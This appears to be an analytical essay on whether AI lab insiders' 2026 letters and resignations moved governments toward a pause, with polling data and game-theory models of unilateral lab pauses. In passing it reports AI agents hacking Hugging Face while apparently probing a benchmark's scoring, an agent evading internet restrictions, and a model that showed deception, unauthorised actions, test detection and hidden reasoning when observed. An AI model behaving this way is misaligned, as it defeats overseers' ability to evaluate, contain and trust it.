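Employees who sign letters or resign in public often hope for a pause that governments support. The second half of 2026 is the best test so far of whether they can bring one closer, but their influence is hard to separate from that of other events in the same months, which included a serious hack, a major model launch and preparations for two very large share offerings.

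Attention is only a first step towards a pause. Politicians would have to turn it into promises and then binding rules, and the labs would have to slow down as a result.

### From the Hugging Face hack to the staff letter

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The test covered GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model that refused fewer requests. According to The Decoder, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, then gained enough privileges to reach a machine with internet access. From there they used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's live systems. METR's August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

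Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI disclosed its role in the week of 20 July and restricted access to the unreleased model.

The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it. The signers wanted Washington to support tools for pacing AI development, but did not specify which tools, who should control them or when to use them. Collecting so many signatures at rival companies takes time, so the organisers had probably started before OpenAI's disclosure, but the hack gave them a vivid example just as the letter came out.

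The letter had more than 1,000 signatures when it was first reported. One copy of the website lists 1,171, and a day after publication Nolan reported more than 1,200. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists, the signers included four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, also signed. These names probably made it safer for junior staff to sign, since a company would find it hard to punish people for agreeing with its own chief scientist.

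The signers' comments on the website show little agreement about what should happen next. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become sprawling. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what models can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock and wanted "much, much better coordination". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many signers and that "they don't want a pause".

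OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, Gold reported. Anthropic welcomed the agreement on tools for pacing, which it said included the ability to slow development. Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist had signed the letter, and Google did not immediately respond. On the day the letter appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

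### The September warnings

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. According to a Reuters account on NDTV, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" moments after OpenAI admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems. Sanders and Casar announced their bill the same day. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

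Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September over what he saw as a reckless race. His views were familiar to his colleagues, one of whom wrote in an internal message quoted by The Irish Times that "Jacob took the group chat public". Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk the same day, and other current lab employees soon joined in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that AI might kill everyone and "we need to slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind was "worried that AI will kill us all". Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quoted Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called the pace "frankly terrifying", and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and said Coxon was right.

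Six people at the labs told The New York Times that some workers were also urging executives to pause until proper safeguards existed, according to The Irish Times. Altman told an employee meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published his call for the industry to pace itself, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported him.

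Other executives disagreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs their chips, dismissed the idea of a pause. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to set its own pace, and argued that the threat of legal liability already gave labs a strong incentive to prevent harm.

### What governments did

Some members of Congress reacted within days. Representative Ro Khanna called the warnings "a wake-up call to the Congress" and wanted a new agency to regulate AI. Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for investigations. Hawley opened one into OpenAI, but Axios reported that it concerned the Hugging Face breach. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. On 5 October the New York City Council questioned lab representatives and recently departed employees, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to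 NYC council* (2026).

In her annual speech to the European Parliament, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing AI were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that she joined the calls for a pause and invited the leading labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. She is the clearest example of a senior official who cited insiders' warnings as a reason to change policy. But Europe would lose less from a slowdown than the United States would, because it has almost no frontier AI companies.

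Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September, calling the alarm a "hoax" and arguing that slowing down would only help China. Five days later he announced plans for a government AI force, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

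On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he now called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. This put a senior official in charge of the subject, but no law specifically empowers Clayton to stop a training run.

The accord includes outside scrutiny, which Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier, but sets no limit on how fast anyone may train models. Neither the accord nor the talks with China created the programme that the July signers had requested, which would develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. The request was modest, since Washington could have paid for research on verification without slowing any company.

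Binding rules had advanced even less by early December. The House was in recess from September until November, and Congress passed no law limiting frontier training. The whistleblower bill and California's lawsuit against OpenAI were unresolved. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may help a future bill. Data centres were a prominent issue in several races, but voters who opposed a noisy data centre did not necessarily want a pause.

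The labs did slow some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after further trouble with its agents, it announced another pause, this time in training its latest models. Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run by two months. These delays set the companies back, but each chose what to stop and when to start again. Scores OpenAI published in November showed its pretraining improving much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, so the pauses interrupted a race that had been speeding up.

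### Did public opinion change?

Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before the letter. The table pairs similar questions from before and after the summer. The earlier figures come from Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), Çelebi's *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (2026), and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The later figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

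| Question | Before the letter | After Coxon resigned |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI development slow down? | 66% agreed that it needed to (Ipsos, March 2026) | 55% said slowing it would be good, 13% bad (Reuters/Ipsos, September) |
| Is AI moving too fast? | 71% said yes (Economist/YouGov, May 2026) | 64% said yes (AP-NORC, October) |
| Caution or staying ahead of other countries? | About 80% chose caution, 20% speed (Fox News, December 2025) | 73% chose safety, 23% staying ahead (Reuters/Ipsos, September) |

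The later figure for caution is lower in every row. This doesn't prove that support fell, because the pollsters used different wording and samples, and many respondents to the September poll on slowing down were unsure. But there is little sign of a surge in support.

Polls that repeated a question show small changes. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, sampling error alone could produce a change of almost four points. Concern had also been rising before the letter. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July.

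Coxon's resignation can't explain much of the support for the Sanders–Casar bill either. Data for Progress published a poll the day after he resigned showing that 68% of likely voters favoured the bill, so it had probably finished most of its interviews before he resigned.

Insiders may have drawn people's attention to the issue more than they changed their minds about it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost a quarter of British adults told the polling firm Opinium that the warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. An Opinium director attributed this to warnings from people inside the industry. But people often misjudge why they changed a habit, and Opinium did not check whether their AI use had changed.

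The public supports some measures much more than others. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that when Public First asked American adults in mid-September whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or continue it, 48% chose a pause and 31% wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but it paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, which should have reduced agreement. A politician could therefore address most of this concern with testing and audits, without a pause.

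### The walkout of 20 October

In October, the nonprofit Irreplaceable organised a national walkout that tested whether the concern would bring people onto the streets. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had launched Irreplaceable in August. It wanted a freeze on new AI development until ordinary people had a say in how AI is used, a share of the money it makes and better protection from its dangers, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* compared the campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, and claimed that a million people had filled Central Park for that movement's 1982 rally.

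The crowds were far smaller this time. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at a campus north of New York City. Events took place in about 50 cities and campuses. If each had drawn 50 people, the national total would have been 2,500.

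Many protesters had concerns that a pause in frontier training would not address. Students at Florida A&M University were worried about surveillance. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that speakers in Colorado talked about jobs, cheating in class and the environment, and that the Denver organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston the head of the state teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). A broad coalition can apply more pressure, but politicians may be able to satisfy much of it with rules on schools and data centres.

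Marches in San Francisco did not grow after the insiders spoke up. About 400 people marched past the labs on 11 July, before the hack became public, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that only dozens marched on 17 September, nine days after Coxon's resignation. The comparison is rough because the July march was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday. Still, the huge online audience did not lead to large protests outside the labs' offices, and no federal freeze followed the October walkout.

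### The backlash

Opponents accused the labs of stirring up fear for profit. The French developer Mistral said that OpenAI and Anthropic were using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. Mistral has its own interest in avoiding such rules, but its complaint is plausible, because a company with thousands of staff can afford audits and licences more easily than a small rival. Alarm about safety did little visible damage to OpenAI's standing with investors. NDTV reported that the company was considering a funding round that would value it at $1.5 trillion.

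The accusation that extinction warnings are marketing fits the executives better than their staff. A company would hardly want a researcher to announce that neither it nor its main competitor was acting responsibly. In the French part of the Public First poll, 49% thought lab employees who warned of extinction were sincere, while 25% thought the warnings were a marketing ploy. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% suspected marketing. Insiders therefore have a credibility problem even with a public that shares their concern.

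Critics also attack effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. It has supplied much of the money and many of the researchers for AI safety. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to the movement, was funding fellowships that placed AI advisers in congressional offices. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics can present each new warning as another case of a well-funded network repeating its own views.

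Shared funding and friendships mean that worried researchers may not have formed their views independently. Those ties don't explain the Hugging Face hack, which didn't depend on anyone's philosophy. The July letter is also evidence against part of the charge, because people at Meta and Google signed it, as well as people at Anthropic, where the movement's influence has been strongest.

Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to preserve American dominance of advanced AI, NDTV reported. This is awkward for anyone who wants a treaty, because an American lab that asks for a slowdown while campaigning to keep chips from China gives Beijing a reason to doubt that the slowdown would apply equally to both sides. In the United States, Trump wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Insiders thus faced suspicion in both Washington and China that a pause would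 help the other country.

Party politics may be a more lasting obstacle. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The gap grew over three years, so the September warnings can't explain all of it. A law to pause AI would need Republican votes to override Trump's veto, and three years of warnings from experts and insiders had not raised concern among conservatives.

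### How much credit do insiders deserve?

The order of events rules out some claims about what the letter and Coxon's resignation achieved, and makes others more plausible.

| Development | What else could explain it | Likely contribution of insiders' public acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | The Hugging Face hack and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Small |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 3 September | The summer's incidents and the sponsors' existing views | None from Coxon, who resigned later; perhaps a little from the letter |
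| Executives' calls for a slowdown, September | The incidents and the prospect of regulation | Large |
| White House accord, 29 September | Executives' calls and political pressure before an election | Indirect |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed 30 September | It began before OpenAI disclosed the hack, according to Axios | None at the start |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | The hack itself | Small |
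| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, November | Amodei said that no security incident prompted it | Possibly large |

The ratings in the last column are judgements. The best evidence that insiders had influence is how quickly executives responded. For seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack, the labs' leaders mostly talked about being able to slow down in future. Within four days of Coxon's resignation, Altman had told staff that OpenAI would slow down with its rivals, and Amodei had written that the industry must do so now. Employees had been asking for a slowdown in the meantime, and the labs depend on them.

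The evidence isn't conclusive. METR's report and the Astra launch came less than two weeks before Coxon's posts, so Amodei may already have been writing his essay when Coxon posted. He also had a commercial reason to speak, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and would have had to explain any later disaster to its new investors. But the sale also gave him a reason to avoid frightening those investors.

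Earlier warnings suggest that the insiders would have had less influence without the incidents. Hinton and others had said much the same in previous years and reached far fewer people than Coxon did. An incident gives people a concrete example to cite when they warn of danger. The insiders probably also made the incidents matter more to the public. A hack of one company by another company's software could easily have remained a story about computer security, but researchers who worked on such systems told the public that it was a sign of something worse.

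Staff letters and resignations have influenced governments much less than executives. So far, insiders have done more to make a pause respectable inside the industry than to bring one closer in law. The warmest political responses came mostly from politicians who already favoured regulation. Trump, whose support matters most for a pause before 2029, dismissed the danger in public and then signed an accord without limits on training. The accord could be a first step towards binding rules or a way to avoid them.

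### People who stayed and people who left

Employees who stayed in their jobs reached the widest agreement. A letter making a careful request was signed by 1,200 people from rival labs, who probably would not have resigned together, and two of their employers endorsed it within a day. But the letter was cautious enough that readers could see it as a call for a slowdown, a call for research or a way for companies to look responsible, and the government could ignore it without refusing anything specific.

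Coxon got far more attention on his own, partly because a resignation made a better news story than a signature. He could also accuse both of his former employers by name of gambling with people's lives, an accusation unlikely to appear in any letter signed by Anthropic's chief executive.

But much of what the public heard afterwards came from people who had not left. Irreplaceable's walkout page used seven quotations to recruit supporters, two from senators and five from people who had worked at the labs. Of those five, only Coxon had resigned. The Straits Times' report on the September poll named Hubinger and gave his 10% figure, but described Coxon only as a researcher at Anthropic. LBC's report on changing habits in Britain also cited Hubinger.

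Hubinger spoke in response to Coxon, so neither can take all the credit. A letter can also prompt colleagues to speak up if someone uses it to start a blunter conversation. Bluntness may matter more than whether the speaker still works at the lab, since Gao's post from inside OpenAI was as stark as anything Coxon wrote.

An employee who is thinking of resigning has a practical reason to talk to trusted colleagues first. The company can wait for news coverage to fade if no colleague is ready to confirm the warning, but if several are ready to do so under their own names, politicians can learn something about the whole lab from the resignation.

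## Whether one company's pause would slow the others

A chief executive can stop a training run without waiting for a law, and in 2026 two stopped some of their companies' work. Whether a unilateral pause makes the world safer depends largely on what rivals do. They might stop too, carry on, or speed up to win the paused company's customers and researchers.

### Two labs deciding whether to stop

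Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race, and each scores the outcomes by how much it likes them. The first number in each cell is lab A's score and the second is lab B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and B can reason the same way. So both race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used for the labs' position in July.

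With these scores, A would race whatever it believed about B, even if it were certain that B would pause.

But the score of 4 assumes that winning the race alone is the best thing that can happen to a company. An executive who thinks that a hurried winner might lose control of its AI should score it lower. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, and p is the chance that B pauses. A's expected scores are then

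pausing: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Pausing is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will do the safer thing if it is confident enough that the other will too. A needs less confidence when an unsafe win looks more dangerous, because racing alone is then worth less. Pausing is better once p exceeds one third if racing alone is worth 1, and once p exceeds two thirds if it is worth 2.5.

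Some people at the labs talk as if they were in an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", but said coordination would be hard, according to Shapira's *Special Report*. The OpenAI employee roon later wrote that he would "likely press that magic button" for a coordinated global slowdown. A policy lead at Google DeepMind replied with a mocking meme. Shapira complained that this left people guessing whether Hassabis spoke for the company, and a rival trying to estimate p would have the same difficulty.

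A company can also make statements like these while giving up very little. When Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism in June, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the company wanted people to discuss an "option" it did not plan to use. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, he described the call as "cost-free" rhetoric timed for the company's share sale. A lab that intended to race would have a reason to say the same thing, since it would gain if a rival believed it and stopped, so a company has to give something up to change a rival's estimate by much.

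### Irving's trial pause

In November 2026, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way for a company to pause without risking everything. A frontier lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it has stopped capability research. The narrower version would stop all frontier training runs, and the wider one would also stop small experiments aimed at making models more capable.

The lab defines the pause itself. Irving thinks this is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, because managers can define it by existing teams and projects and disrupt other work less. The lab also says it would like to work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and gradually fit it to what they do. During the pause, capability researchers work on alignment or products, which should help the company keep its staff and income. If nobody else pauses, the lab resumes training.

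The option to resume makes the gamble much cheaper. Start with both labs racing and scoring 1 each. If the rival matches the pause, the first lab's score rises to 3, a gain of 2. If the rival doesn't, the first lab loses some ground and goes back to racing. Suppose that costs it 0.2, and m is the chance of a match. The trial is worthwhile when

2m > 0.2(1 − m)

or when m is above about 9%. A lab that thought its rivals would probably ignore it could still have good reason to try.

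The 9% figure assumes that the lab loses little if the trial fails and that a matched pause lasts. If the lab lost researchers or customers it could never win back, and the loss from a failed trial was 1 instead of 0.2, the chance of a match would have to exceed a third. It would also have to exceed a third if the loss stayed at 0.2 but a matched pause broke down so quickly that the lab gained only 0.4.

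The threat to resume also gives the rival a reason to stop, even if it would prefer to win alone. Suppose the scores in the table are monthly, and the first lab waits one month before resuming. Over two months, a rival that refuses to pause scores 5 (4, then 1), while one that matches the pause scores 6 (3 each month). Refusing scores higher over a single month, but matching scores higher over two or more.

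This reasoning fails if a one-month lead could decide the race, because the rival would then take the payoff of 4 and not worry about later months. So a trial pause is more promising while every company still expects the race to continue for some time. Plan C, however, saves the pause until superintelligence is close.

### Why a conditional promise may be harder to get

Irving argues that a company would not necessarily be more willing to promise to pause if its rivals do than to pause alone, and criticises Alexander for treating the game theory as simple. A company that pauses alone has to decide only what to do with its own work. One that has made a conditional promise must later judge whether its rivals have met the condition. The evidence will be ambiguous, and interpreting it will involve guessing how they would respond. Irving argues that companies don't usually act on evidence of that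 kind.

OpenAI's charter, which Shapira cites, has included a related promise since 2018. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it doesn't say who would estimate that chance or decide whether a rival's values were good enough. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in November 2026, when some forecasters thought superintelligence could be a year away.

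Even a fairly precise condition for ending a pause can prove flawed within days. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top-level model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its Astra or Sol models or another company caught up. OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol that same week. Read literally, the condition would have freed Anthropic almost at once, although Sol did not replace the powerful model OpenAI had just cancelled.

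Irving's plan needs a similar judgement, but later. When evidence about rivals is unclear, labs that have only promised to pause if others do will keep racing. A lab in a trial pause has already stopped, but if it were losing customers, it would soon find a reason to restart. It would help if the lab announced in advance how long the trial would last and what would count as a rival matching it, such as postponing a specific training run and letting evaluators confirm the delay.

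Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. They could use it to agree on such definitions, including how to describe a halted training run, and on how to check that a run has halted. An agreement to halt their runs together would still create the antitrust problem.

### What could go wrong

Alexander (2026) warns in *Against SURA* that a failed pause could use up the lead that Plan C depends on. If a lab with a one-month lead stopped for three months and its rivals kept going, it would come back about two months behind. Other critics add that a company that uses up its lead now may be unable to pause later, when a pause might achieve more.

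This objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one, and it depends on there being a lead worth saving. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead at the critical point, an early trial would give up little.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also worries about security: if a lab built a very powerful model and then delayed using it for safety reasons, someone could well steal the model or the methods behind it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. The risk of theft favours an early trial over a last-minute pause, because only the early trial could stop a lab before it has such a model.

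A failed trial might also make the next one harder. If a leading lab stopped, nobody followed and it went back to work, executives elsewhere would lower their estimates of p, and politicians might decide that restraint doesn't spread. Some of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so its managers might leave it out of their calculation.

### Closing the company altogether

Another proposal is for a frontier company to shut down and say publicly that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe and won't be responsible for a product that could kill everyone. Supporters think politicians would struggle to ignore a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They concede that one closure probably wouldn't produce regulation or coordination by itself, but they think shutting down is better than racing while doing some safety research.

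Closing is much riskier than Irving's trial because it can't be reversed. In the game above, a failure would lose the full point, so the chance of a match would have to exceed a third for closing to be worthwhile. Closing would also remove the rival's incentive to match. A company in a trial pause can offer to stay stopped if others join it and threaten to resume if they don't, but a company that has closed can only hope its example persuades people.

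A pause by OpenAI or Anthropic would set a very persuasive example, because nobody would suspect a marketing stunt. A smaller lab's pause might have the opposite effect. One critic of the idea expects the public to think that the company was losing money and had invented a noble excuse for its failure, or that regulation had made it uncompetitive.

Shutting down would also end the company's safety research. Supporters answer that a company could instead stop building new models and spend its entire budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out. Its researchers could study existing models and arrange access to rivals' newer ones. The money from Anthropic's share sale could pay for a great deal of alignment research, but the new shareholders expected the company to grow. Supporters believe that Anthropic could legally stop because it is a public benefit corporation, a type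 of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. They are less sure that OpenAI could.

They also reasonably ask anyone who says a careful company should stop one day, but not yet, what would have to happen first, how the company would recognise it, and why anyone should believe it would then stop. Irving's trial could help answer the last question, since a company that had already stopped once would be easier to believe.

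### What happened when labs paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, but none of these measures completely stopped capability research.

| Company and month | What it held back | Trigger | How long, and how it ended | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for the first; the largest run began on 28 August | Anthropic also paused some training, after incidents of its own |
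| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Followed break-ins by Claude during tests | Several weeks for the environments | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got round internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot | No fixed end; OpenAI would resume once confident in new safeguards | No clear slowdown |
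| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next pretraining run | The company's own decision; Amodei said no incident prompted it | About two months, until January | Too early to tell |

In August both companies slowed part of their work at about the same time. Each had just had trouble with its own agents, which is enough to explain its slowdown without assuming that one lab was matching the other. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of the month. The environments it paused are the simulated tasks and settings in which a model practises during reinforcement learning.

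OpenAI's August pause gave it time to tighten security but didn't settle whether its Astra model was safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company that matched a rival's pause would want to know what the rival had to establish before restarting.

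The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of how a competitor responds, because Anthropic had a clear opportunity to hold back. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was in a position to do so, since its Opus 5.5 was then ahead at the top end. About six weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz judged the best choice for the hardest tasks in *AI #194*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of that, and Google released two new models around the same time.

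However, OpenAI hadn't given Anthropic much reason to reciprocate. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI dropped the model in the normal course of business because it wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also planned to train the same base model further and use it in later versions. A competitor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was just skipping a faulty product.

The episode does suggest that a lab can hold back a model for a few weeks without falling far behind. According to Mowshowitz, by 19 November GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index and was three points behind it on an index run by Artificial Analysis. He later found Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. OpenAI was still close to the front after about seven weeks without its planned flagship. This is consistent with a failed trial setting a lab back only a little, although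 stopping research for seven weeks would set it back more than skipping a release.

These cases show that rivals don't automatically slow down when one lab does. They are weak evidence against Irving's plan, though, because neither company publicly offered to keep pausing if others joined it. Product launches also lag behind research. A model Google released in November might reflect training decisions from months earlier, so a lab could have slowed its research in October without outsiders noticing until 2027.

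Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to what Irving describes, because the company chose the terms and moved some capability engineers to safety work. To turn the delay into a real trial, Anthropic could say what it wants rivals to do by January and let an evaluator confirm that the run hasn't started. OpenAI could respond with its own delay or a commitment based on the pretraining-loss limit it proposed in November.

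Staff had the clearest influence on the cancelled release, because researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. An agent's action directly triggered the training pause in September, although staff still had to recognise the danger. Employees had been asking for a slower pace for months before Anthropic delayed its run, but the company's leaders made the decision.

Employees at other labs could have more influence after a rival stops, because they could ask their own executives to match a specific pause instead of asking for restraint in general. In the example above, staff who raised the chance of a match from 5% to 10% would make the trial worth attempting. Executives at the first lab would have to know about that support beforehand, and a public letter is one practical way to show it.

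### How far ahead are the leaders?

A lab's lead limits how long it can pause alone without falling behind, and leads are hard to measure. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's advantage with Fable 5.2 lasted about a week, until GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. But labs often keep their best models private for months, so either company might have been well ahead with an unreleased model. CA23's estimate of Anthropic's future lead is only a critic's judgement, but the public scores don't contradict it.

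Chinese labs are further behind. Epoch found that their models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, counting from public release. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, because American labs tend to hold their best models back for longer. Some of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so open-weight models probably lag by a similar amount. These models make a pause harder to sustain, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

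Part of China's progress comes from following closely behind the Americans, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese labs train on the answers of American models, copy techniques that already work, and buy training data after it has become cheaper. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks training on American models' answers closes roughly half of that gap.

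If every American lab slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not erase it. Delaying the release of finished models by six months might hardly change the gap, because Chinese labs would also get new models to learn from six months later.

American labs are also trying to stop the copying. They now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects copiers to find ways round them. If the defences held, Chinese labs would fall further behind, which would give American companies more time to pause. But Chinese labs would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

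A pause by only one American company would do little to slow Chinese labs, because they could keep learning from the other American companies. The company that paused would have to worry first about its American competitors, which may be only weeks behind. If the leading American labs all paused, they might have several months before a Chinese lab caught up.

A lab could also slow down without stopping. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that each doubling of computing power corresponds to about three months, since a 16-fold difference is four doublings and 13 months divided by four is 3.25. If the same relationship holds within the United States, a lab that moved half its frontier computing power to safety research would fall about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. Anthropic would probably lose first place by doing that, but it would still be ahead of the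 Chinese labs.
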